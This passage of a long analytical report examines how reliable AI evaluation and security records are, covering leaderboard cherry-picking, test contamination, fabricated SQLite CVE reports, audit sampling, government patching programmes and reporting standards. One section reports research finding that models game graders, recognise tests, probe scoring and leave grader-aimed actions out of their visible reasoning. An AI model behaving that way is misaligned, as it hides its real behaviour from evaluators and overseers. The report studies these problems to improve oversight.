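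A stricter browser would have rejected "HONK" and Microsoft's string, but accepted another string that a blog post recommended for getting cookies past any privacy setting. That string appeared on 4,360 sites and broke none of the rules that Leon and colleagues tested. They looked for written privacy policies at 30 of these sites, found them at 15, and couldn't properly match any of the 15 to the codes. They expected a stricter browser to reduce the errors they had counted, but thought errors that software can't easily detect might increase.

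Checking the format isn't enough, because a company can lie using valid codes. Someone has to compare what the company says with what it does, and there has to be a penalty for false statements. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a privacy policy written in P3P, a machine-readable format, was legally binding. Yet by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive privacy policies, had not brought a case over a machine-readable one.

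### Reporting only the best runs

A record can mislead even when every number in it is true, if the developer has left out worse results. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes are used to calculate each model's score. Developers could test many variants and publish only the score of the one they chose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4.

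Some of the best variant's lead is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference is within the expected statistical noise. It is, but a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. The published margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average two standard errors above the mean, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high.

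The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new visitors vote. LMArena seems right that the gain would shrink, since fresh votes on the same model will correct a lucky score. Neither side is neutral, because several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product.

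Fresh votes don't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version Meta had released to the public.

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been before luck could explain a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies add few chances of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related variants give as much chance of a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones.

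They applied the method to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. One lead near the top lost its statistical support if the developer had tried three or more variants. But of 394 leads between neighbouring models, 391 lacked support even assuming nobody had hidden anything. This suggests that ordinary noise undermines more of these comparisons than selective reporting does. It doesn't mean the whole ranking is meaningless, because neighbours in such a long list are bound to be close.

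The obvious remedy is to publish every run. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish all private results permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once. They suggest a maximum of three. LMArena chose a milder remedy. If more than 10 models were tested in parallel before a release, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes.

Registering safety tests in advance would show whether any tests or runs were missing from the record. It works best when someone other than the developer controls the questions, because a developer who has them can try ten variants in private and then register only the eleventh run.

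### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on the test. Evaluators call a test contaminated when its questions are in a model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. The model may then repeat answers it remembers from training.

Even training on questions similar to those in a test can double a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the same style. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to votes by people.

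A good way to check whether a model was trained on the test questions is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. If a record includes every question, a developer can search its training data for them, but the next model may also learn them from the published record. Publishing only a hash of each question avoids this and still lets a developer find exact copies, though not reworded ones.

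A model can also behave well on a test because it recognizes the test, or because it has learned to do whatever earns a good score. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a grader, usually software, rates highly. The model may learn to do what its developers want or what it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a test can't show which of these the model learned.

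Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise.

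| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An honesty test whose grader obviously rewards honesty might therefore find that the late version breaks its promise only 9% of the time. The record would be accurate but a very poor guide to how the model behaves on a job where it expects a reward for finishing. These were unfinished versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend appeared on only some of the tasks. Still, the results are a reason to expect good scores to become less informative as developers do more of this training.

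Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and sided with the user. Real evaluations have similar problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents in one evaluation had tried to learn how the scoring worked.

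Evaluators can look for this in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, used another model to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. But a model doesn't always write down its reasons. On tests designed to reveal actions aimed at the grader, Højmark and colleagues found such actions in 39–42% of the transcripts from two versions in the o3 line, but reasoning about graders in only 30–32%. Including the reasoning makes a record more useful, but the absence of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence of good behaviour.

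### Flooding the register

People sometimes judge security work by the number of flaws it finds, and a false report counts as much as a real one until somebody checks it. In July 2026, a new account on GitHub, a site where people share code, published 55 vulnerability reports, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. Berger (2026) found in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that 54 were fabricated and that the other described a real bug but included unverified CVE data.

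One of them, CVE-2026-51302, supposedly described a flaw in which SQLite kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. It blamed a function that wasn't in the version named in the report, because SQLite's developers added that function only in 2025. The table follows this entry and others from the same batch:

| Date | What happened | What nobody had done |
|---|---|---|
| July 27 | MITRE, which assigned the CVE numbers, published the entry. | Asked SQLite's developers, or looked for the function in the code |
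| July 28 | The entry gained a severity score and a flaw type. | Run the sample attack |
| July 29 | Red Hat, a Linux company, rated the flaw 10.0, with 21 product entries listed as affected. | Compared the report with the code in those products |
| July 30 | MITRE published another fake SQLite entry. | Held back reports from the same account |
| July 31 | MITRE rejected the batch. | |
| August 1 | SUSE, another Linux company, still rated a rejected entry "important". | Updated the copy |

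The early dates come from the change log in NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), a page by the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre. Berger writes that NVD flagged the entries as critical, with a score of 9.8 for this one. But NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) shows no NIST assessment under version 4.0 of CVSS and lists CISA as the source of the flaw type, so the 9.8 probably came from CISA too. Red Hat's score of 10.0 came from the same answers as the imaginary mail program's in the earlier example, except that Red Hat marked Scope as changed. The scoring system worked as designed, but none of its eight questions is about whether the flaw exists.

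On the morning of July 28, Nair (2026), in *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, passed one of the fake reports to the maintainers of Fedora, a version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors. Within five hours, Fedora's SQLite maintainer had read the code, tried the sample attack and closed the report as "completely bogus". Yet Red Hat's critical rating for CVE-2026-51302 appeared in the Dutch log about eleven hours later. The maintainer had linked two fake reports to the same GitHub account, but this didn't stop the others.

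SQLite's lead developer publicly warned of fake CVEs on July 29. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026), he complains that MITRE accepts entries from anyone but demands validation before removing one, and says that MITRE never contacted the project. Another fake, *CVE-2026-51294*, was published on July 30, a day after his warning (OpenCVE, 2026). *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that MITRE and most others who assign CVE numbers for code they didn't write work on an honour system, and often lack the money or software to verify a report.

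Corrections also spread unevenly. The copies collected in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026) include the SUSE rating from about nine hours after the rejection and a Red Hat file from August 4. The Red Hat file still listed one product entry as affected and four as "fixed", although there was nothing to fix. For a related entry, the Red Hat page *CVE-2026-51300* now states that Red Hat's products are unaffected and that SQLite's developers have confirmed the flaw is fictitious.

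Software could have done some of the missing checks in seconds. Of the six SQLite reports that Berger examined closely, two named functions that weren't in the stated version, and a third cited line 3555 of a file with 2,706 lines. A careful forger could copy real function names from the code, so running each report's sample attack is a better test. None of the six sample attacks caused a crash.

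Rejecting every report written with AI would be a mistake. Berger used a detector that labelled the whole batch as AI-generated, but this is weak evidence that a report is false. One SQLite release this year consisted mostly of fixes for bugs that AI had found, according to the blogger Vivian Voss. Evidence from the project itself is more informative. For example, the page for a real SQLite flaw, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-11822* (2026), links to two fixes by the developers. But requiring a fix before publication would delay warnings about unfixed flaws, so requiring a working demonstration would be better.

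In September, CISA proposed ways to measure the quality of CVE data, including how often entries need correcting after publication. The plan has no targets or deadlines, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026). A low correction rate could mean either that the entries are accurate or that complaints go unanswered.

### Signatures and attested runs

A digital signature lets readers check who made a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The author's software combines the file with a secret key to produce a code, which anyone can check with a matching public key. If somebody later changes a "fail" to a "pass", the code will no longer match the file.

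A valid signature doesn't show that a record's contents are true or that the test was sound. MITRE published the fake SQLite entries and Facebook sent "HONK", so both could have carried valid signatures. Signing is still useful when false records are penalized, because it makes it harder for a company to deny filing one.

An attested run links a result to the test that produced it. A protected part of a processor takes hashes of the testing program, the questions and the model's files. It then runs the test and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Readers can confirm that a specific model produced the score, even if the developer keeps the model secret. If the developer also published the hash of the released model, readers could tell whether it was the one tested.

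Attestation would make it very difficult to invent a score, but it wouldn't improve a bad set of questions. It wouldn't reveal 26 other runs that the developer chose not to publish, unless the developer had to register them. Readers would also have to trust the chip's maker. And if the model runs on the company's own servers, customers can't easily confirm that they are using the version with the published hash.

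### Reruns and independent access

Instance-level data allow two kinds of check. The easier one is to score the saved answers again, which can reveal scoring mistakes but not invented answers. The other is to give the model the same questions again and compare the new answers with the saved ones. Reruns of HELM tests exposed several unintentional errors.

A checker can rerun just part of a test. Suppose a developer reports 90% accuracy for a model whose real accuracy is 80%. The checker reruns 100 randomly chosen questions and flags the result if the model gets 84 or fewer right. This would catch the exaggeration almost nine times out of ten, and would wrongly flag an honest developer less than 5% of the time. Small exaggerations are much harder to catch. The checker also needs access to the same version of the model and the same settings, and most AI records don't include these.

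Answering some questions requires access to the developer's own data. For the 2026 investigation, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and they took no payment. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, published a summary under the same title.

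The investigators openly stated the limits of their access. OpenAI defined the period as July 7–13, and nearly all the data came from that week, although OpenAI has described related events from May onwards and after July 13. The agreement also did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. Readers can therefore see how narrow the investigation was, but OpenAI still had a large say in what an outsider could examine.

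Outside testers can also ask the developer about things that would make a result misleading. METR did this with an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 and reports that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence in the results. Asking helps, but testers are still taking the developer's word unless someone can check the answers.

### How many records to check

Nobody can investigate every record this thoroughly, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If 5% of the records in a large register are wrong, each one chosen at random has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all n records in a sample are right is therefore 0.95^n, and the sample needs to be large enough to bring this below 5%:

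```
0.95^58 = 0.051
0.95^59 = 0.048
```

Checking 59 records therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is wrong. The number needed depends on how common the errors are, and hardly at all on the size of the register:

| Share of records that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the checker chooses the records and recognizes every wrong one. It doesn't apply if the company chooses which records to show. If the checker notices only half of the errors, detecting a 5% error rate requires a sample of 119 records. Finding one wrong record also doesn't show how many others there are, and estimating a 5% error rate to within two percentage points would take about 450 records.

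Sampling can discourage false records as well as find them, if the penalty is large enough. If an overseer checks 5% of records at random and a company saves $10,000 by filing a false one, the penalty must exceed $200,000 before filing honestly is cheaper on average. Most of the schemes described above had no such penalty or never imposed it.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a small batch of fakes. Even if all 54 fabricated reports had become CVE entries, they would have made up about 0.05% of the year's total, and a checker would have needed a random sample of about 5,500 entries for a 95% chance of finding one. But all 54 reports came from the same new account, and a checker who picked one of that account's reports at random would have had a 98% chance of finding a fake.

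## When shared security data changed what overseers did

An accurate record is useful only if somebody acts on it. Two US government programmes provide the best evidence that shared security data can prompt people to act. The State Department turned scans of its computers into grades for embassies, and CISA turned reports of attacks into a list of flaws that federal agencies had to fix by a deadline. Problems got fixed in both cases, but it's harder to tell how many would have been fixed anyway.

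### Grades for embassies

Congress began grading federal departments on computer security in 2002, and the State Department got four Fs and a D- in the first five years. At the time, the department wrote a new security assessment of its main network every three years. It later counted 150 to 200 significant software changes on the network every week, so the written assessments were out of date by the time they were printed.

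In July 2008, the State Department started grading its own sites with a system called iPost. GAO's *Information Security* (2011) describes how scanners and other tools checked Windows computers on the department's main unclassified network, and how iPost assigned points to each weakness. iPost scored ten categories of weakness, including known flaws, missing patches, insecure settings, old passwords and missed scans.

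For known flaws, State cubed the CVSS severity score and divided by 100. Without this step, two flaws scoring 4 would have counted as much as one scoring 8, which State considered far more dangerous. With it, the two lesser flaws add up to 1.28 points and the serious one gets 5.12. Under the rules in August 2010, a computer might score as follows:

| Problem | Points |
|---|---|
| One flaw with a CVSS score of 8 | 5.12 |
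| Two missing critical patches | 20 |
| Virus definitions two days past the grace period | 12 |
| Total | 37.12 |

The site's grade depended on the average for its computers. At first, an average of 40 or less earned an A+, so a site full of computers like this one would have got the top grade. State admitted that this standard was "hardly laudable", but it wanted managers to see that they could succeed.

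Local staff could see daily which problems carried the most points, and senior managers received the grades monthly. Sites graded C- or lower for three months in a row were supposed to get a warning letter. Between April 2009 and March 2010, 62 of 483 sites got one, and GAO found six more that should have.

Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*, told Congress as the State Department's chief information security officer that measured risk had fallen by nearly 90% at overseas sites and 89% at domestic ones in the year to July 2009.

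Of the 40 officials who answered GAO's survey, 31 looked at iPost at least once a week, and 32 said that scoring each flaw was very or moderately helpful in deciding what to fix first. The sample wasn't representative.

### How much of the fall was real

Much of the 89% drop was probably real, at least on the computers that iPost covered. The points came mostly from software that inspected the machines, so a manager couldn't remove them by typing "in place". But there are several reasons not to read that as a fall in the danger to the department.

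In March 2009, State transferred 250 points from embassies to headquarters because scanners kept finding an outdated version of Java in a program that headquarters supplied. Embassy staff had objected that they couldn't update it. The transfer was fair and gave the problem to someone who could solve it, but it also improved embassies' scores without any change to their computers. Transfers like this are unlikely to explain the whole fall in scores, because domestic scores should then have risen, unless State left the transferred points out of both totals.

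The scoring also gave some easy fixes a lot of weight. By August 2010, a user account with no recorded date for its last password change carried 200 points, the same as 20 of the worst possible flaws. Neither Streufert nor State's reply to GAO breaks down the 89% by category, so password changes could account for much of it.

Missed scans could also make a site's score look better than it should have. When a computer had gone unscanned for long enough, iPost deleted its old results and gave it a penalty for not reporting. The penalty for missing flaw scans started at 5 points and rose by one a week. A computer with 40 points of known flaws could therefore drop to about 5 because the scanner stopped reaching it, and would take 35 weeks to get back to 40. GAO looked at 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in summer 2010. Only 7% of the scans reached every Windows computer at the site, and 28% reached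 fewer than two-fifths of them. These scans took place a year after the big drop in scores, so they don't show how complete the earlier scans were.

iPost left out the network's roughly 5,000 routers and switches, as well as firewalls, databases and physical security. State also couldn't show GAO how far the points reflected the likelihood of an attack or the harm it would do. GAO warned that lower scores didn't necessarily mean lower risk. State replied that covering everything was impossible, which is true but doesn't answer the warning. The caveat soon got lost anyway. FedTech (2012) quoted a description of the result as a "factor-of-10 reduction of risk", without the word "measured".

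The State Department recorded 2,104 incidents in 2008 and more than 3,000 in the first half of 2010. These figures are of limited use as a check because attackers may have tried harder or staff may have reported more.

The best evidence that the grades themselves mattered is how sites responded after July 2009. According to Streufert, scores stayed fairly stable after that month. By late that year, a disproportionate number of sites had As and Bs, so in early 2010 State began to make each grade three times harder to earn. By July 2010 the total reduction had reached 93%, so about a third of the remaining points had gone. One official told GAO that his grade helped him decide whether to fix flaws or do something else, and that anything below an A meant fixing flaws. Grades seem to have made people work until they got a good one and then stop, so State had to keep raising the standard.

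### A short list with deadlines

In November 2021, CISA launched its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and issued a binding order, *BOD 22-01*, to civilian federal agencies. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021. If they couldn't fix it in time, they had to take the affected equipment off the network. CISA gave no waivers and expected agencies to report their progress automatically through the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) federal dashboard. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

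CISA lists a flaw in its catalogue only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a fix or other remedy exists. The catalogue passed 1,000 entries in 2023, when about 250,000 flaws were known, so CISA was asking agencies to deal quickly with about 0.4% of known flaws.

Several organizations have measured how quickly people repair listed flaws. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, gives CISA's own figures. The Record and SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws* both report a 2024 study by Bitsight, a company that scans other organizations' systems from outside.

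| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average repair time (CISA) | 9 days shorter for listed flaws than for others, and 36 days shorter if they face the internet |
| Share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more (CISA) | Down 72% at federal agencies and 31% at other organizations that use CISA's scanning service |
| Median repair time (Bitsight) | 174 days for listed flaws and 621 for others |
| Meeting CISA's deadlines (Bitsight) | Federal agencies 63% more likely than other organizations |

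Comparing listed flaws with unlisted ones probably exaggerates the effect of the list. Listed flaws all have a remedy and a history of real attacks, so many administrators would have fixed them first anyway. The unlisted group includes flaws that nobody has exploited and some that nobody can fix. CISA also lists old flaws in products that their makers no longer support, and these can be very hard to repair, which creates some bias in the other direction.

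The comparison between federal agencies and other organizations is more informative, since both groups were dealing with listed flaws but only the agencies had to meet the deadlines. Suppose the agencies would otherwise have improved by 31%, like everyone else. They would have had 69% of their original share of long-open flaws left, but they had only 28%. The order would then have removed about 59% of what remained:

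```
1 − 0.28 / 0.69 = 0.59
```

But Goldstein and colleagues don't give the starting levels. If 50% of the agencies' listed flaws had at first been open for 45 days or more, and only 20% of the other organizations', both groups would have ended up at about 14%, and the agencies might just have caught up. The other organizations had also chosen to sign up for CISA's scans, so they may have been unusually careful. They could all read the catalogue too, so this comparison measures the effect of the order and provides little evidence about the effect of the catalogue itself.

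Despite these doubts, the order probably made a real difference at federal agencies, though its effect elsewhere may be fading. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

In June 2026 CISA replaced BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04, which sorts flaws by four questions. *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that CISA publishes the answers to three of them for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether the public can reach the affected machine. CISA studied one large agency and found that 1% of its flaws would need fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that suggests and doubts that more than a hundred agencies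 can meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the guidance doesn't cover flaws under attack before CISA has listed them. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so there are no results yet.

### What the two programmes have in common

Five features could plausibly explain why these programmes changed behaviour when so many other records didn't. Neither programme clearly had all five:

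| Feature | iPost | BOD 22-01 |
|---|---|---|
| A named person who must act | For each computer, but not for each site | Agencies had to assign roles |
| A deadline | None for a single flaw, but a grade every month | Two weeks or six months |
| A short list | No, but points put the problems in order | Yes |
| Data collected from the system | Yes | Mostly, through CDM |
| A reader who can object | Managers could warn sites, and sites could dispute scores | CISA could see late repairs but not punish them |

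The evidence is weakest for naming a responsible person. GAO asked the State Department to identify who was responsible for each site in iPost, after finding that the department was confused about this. State refused because it didn't see the need, and measured risk had fallen without this step.

None of the features seems to be enough by itself. The 1989 security plans had deadlines, but agencies missed most of them. CDM collected data directly from agencies' systems, but the agencies that GAO examined in 2020 didn't base security decisions on it.

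The people under pressure could also usually fix the problem, and this sixth feature may matter as much as any of the others. CISA lists only flaws that have a remedy. iPost linked each flaw to repair instructions, and State moved the Java points when embassies couldn't do anything about them. The need for a known fix is a serious obstacle to copying either programme for AI. If a model sometimes gives dangerous instructions, there may be no patch to install, and the developer may have to retrain the model or delay its release. A grade or deadline would then put pressure on people who don't yet know what to do.

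It's easy to find a pattern that fits two successes and a few failures, though. Testing that pattern would take a study designed for the purpose.

### How to find out whether records help

Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written for NIST, proposes a method for evaluating AI standards that would also work for evaluation records. It begins with a theory of change, which sets out how the work is supposed to lead to the goal. For AI evaluation records, the steps might be:

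1. **Inputs:** evaluators' time and testing software.
2. **Activities:** running the tests and filling in the records.
3. **Outputs:** the records that developers file.
4. **Outcomes:** overseers notice problems, and developers fix them.
5. **Goal:** AI systems harm fewer people.

Lane warns that counting the first three isn't enough to measure impact. A full repository is an output, and it could be full even if nobody read it.

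The evaluator then has to estimate what would have happened without the records. Suppose the share of serious problems that developers fix within a month rises from 40% to 70% after a regulator requires records, while the share among similar developers without the requirement rises from 40% to 60% over the same period. The first group improved by 30 percentage points and the second by 20, so the estimated effect of the records is only 10 points. Lane recommends comparing changes in this way because organizations that adopt a standard voluntarily may differ from the rest to begin with. For example, an AI developer that chooses to publish complete records is probably more careful than one that doesn't.

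Introducing a requirement in stages makes the comparison fairer. State could have scanned every site from the start but sent grades to a random quarter of them, adding another quarter every three months. For the first nine months, the sites still waiting would have shown the effect of scanning alone. Every site would have received grades in the end, so none would have lost much. CISA could have staggered BOD 26-04 in a similar way, but its deadlines start for every agency on the same day. FedRAMP (2026) chose the same day for its cloud providers, so they can't easily serve as a comparison group either.

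BOD 22-01 accidentally created a good test of whether deadlines work. It gave agencies six months to fix a listed flaw with a CVE identifier from late 2020, but two weeks to fix one from early 2021. When the catalogue opened, both kinds of flaw were about a year old, had a remedy and had been used in attacks. If agencies fixed the 2021 flaws much sooner after listing, the shorter deadline is the most likely reason. The main difficulty is that there may not be many flaws so close to the boundary.

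A matched comparison could help separate the effect of the list from the effect of the attacks. Other organizations also keep lists of exploited flaws, so a researcher could pair each flaw on CISA's list with one that appears only on another list, in a similar product and with a patch of the same age. The match would be imperfect because, as *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) points out, CISA's choices reflect what federal agencies need.

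The outcome also has to be measured independently of the record. In iPost's case, the score was both the incentive and the evidence that the incentive worked. State could have hired testers to try to break into a random sample of sites before and after the grades began, allowing the same time for each attempt. Repair times are a better measure than scores, but they don't show whether attackers got in first, and Mascellino notes that a fix rarely removes an intruder. For AI, a regulator could pay an independent team to spend the same number of hours looking for dangerous behaviour in each new model, then check whether the team found less of it after the records became compulsory.

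Lane also wants evaluators to be independent and to collect data before the change begins. This is sound advice, but Lane elsewhere assumes one of the results an evaluation should test, writing that standards developed with their users "inevitably increase innovation".

The biggest practical problem for AI is the small number of leading developers. Lane accepts that too few cases can make a full evaluation impossible, and with half a dozen companies, one unusual company could decide the result. Researchers could instead randomize the people who read the safety reports. They could plant a serious problem in each report, such as a dangerous-capability test that the evaluators abandoned halfway, and prepare the report both as prose and as a structured record. Each reviewer would get one version at random, and the researchers would measure how many reviewers found the problem and how long it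 took them.

If 40% of reviewers found the problem in the prose version and 60% in the structured one, a study with about 95 reviews of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size is affordable and would show whether the format helps people notice problems, but it would be weaker evidence on whether they act on them. The researchers could ask each reviewer whether to approve the model, but it's much easier to say no in an experiment than to hold up a real company's release.

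## How to record the judgement along with the result

Reviewers can find an abandoned test in a safety report only if the evaluators wrote down that they had abandoned it. The score won't reveal it. Before a score can support a decision, an evaluator has to settle at least six things that the number doesn't contain:

- which threat the test is about, including who might misuse the model and for what
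- why this test is evidence about that threat
- how hard the testers pushed the model
- what counted as a right answer
- which result would have been worrying, and why
- what the testers still doubted

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looked for this information in the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with three models in spring 2025. All three companies had tested whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons, but each report left out a detail, which made a result hard to interpret.

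OpenAI gave its o3 model a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. The model had to pick one correct answer from a list, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so o3 seemed to be no better at this work. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, later ran both models with a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published the format it recommends.

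Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, which makes the model look better than it should. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons without publishing a sample, so readers couldn't tell whether the test measured factual recall or planning.

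Even a well-defined score can describe two very different models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing models that always fail on the same tasks from models that fail unpredictably. Suppose two models both score 50%. The first always solves the same half of the tasks, so ten attempts at each task are no better than one. The second has an even chance on every attempt, so if the attempts are independent, it will solve 99.9% of the tasks at least once in ten tries.

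### Four designs for carrying the reasoning

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers most of the six items. It lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test. Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller version. To meet the minimum for thresholds, a developer must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the scores that would count, explain them, and state whether it chose them before the test.

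In one of the standard's sample texts, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test would rule out expert-level help, because human novices score 60% and the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to more testing. A record of only "pass" or "fail" would not show that a low score is stronger evidence than a high one.

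STREAM also asks developers to report what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how long staff had to think about the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. In the sample text on disagreement, three of eight team members object, each for a different reason. An outside panel votes two to one in favor of the majority, and the company keeps its risk rating but agrees to retest the model sooner.

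When Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three company reports, at least one report partly or fully met each of 16 of the 23 criteria. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have falsified the conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria, at most 5 of the 19 that applied to any of Google DeepMind's tests and at most 11 of 23 for Anthropic's.

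All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they found that applying it required some subjective judgement. The companies published their reports before the standard existed, so the figures are a useful baseline but can't show whether STREAM improves reporting. Testing that would require repeating the exercise on recent reports.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. Their template covers who the auditors were, who chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, who reviewed the work, and what would make the result obsolete. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine items, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully the report covered it. The average was 0.86. By a count of their published scores, only seven reports included anything about the auditors' access and resources, and only three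 about how the auditors were chosen or paid. The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report that explains why nobody reviewed the work can earn full marks for that item.

Some of the reasoning is about the test itself, so it doesn't need repeating for every model. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides 27 questions about a test, including who made it, what it measures, who or what judges the answers, and how reliable it is. One question is about the test's purpose, because a test that helps engineers improve a model may be a poor basis for deciding whether to release it. A factsheet can't contain a conclusion about a particular model, so somebody still has to record that elsewhere.

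NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, from January 2026, covers evaluation from choosing a test to reporting the result. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it advises evaluators to document whether a benchmark directly measures what they care about or is only a proxy. It also recommends reporting uncertainty and limiting claims to what the test covered. The Princeton researchers support its suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. In their own tests of customer-service agents, they found from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the accuracy scores didn't show.

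| Design | What is structured | What stays prose | Evidence on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a fuller version | Almost all the answers | Reed and colleagues scored three reports that predate it |
| Audit Cards | Three principles and six features | Justifications, assumptions and limitations | Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports |
| Eval Factsheets | 27 questions, with some mandatory answers | Explanations of the test's method and validity | Its creators filled in three examples |
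| NIST AI 800-2 | A numbered list of practices | The evaluator's whole report | Public comments on a draft |

None of this evidence shows whether readers make better decisions with the extra information. Official guidance also covers interpreting results less thoroughly than running tests. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left interpretation out of its best-practice document on automated evaluations. NIST has since moved on to studies of uplift, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in November that is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

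### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case goes further than a reporting standard, because it sets out a complete argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written them for decades. The author starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them:

```text
Claim: Releasing the model won't make a biological attack much easier.
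  Claim 1: The model can't give expert help with laboratory work.
    Evidence: It scored below doctoral students on a laboratory test.
    Argument: The test is easier than real laboratory work.
  Claim 2: Filters block most dangerous requests.
    Evidence: Testers spent six weeks trying to get past them.
    Argument: Few attackers could spend that long.
```

The links between claims and evidence are structured, and the arguments are prose. Software can check that every claim has some evidence attached, but a person has to judge whether the evidence is any good.

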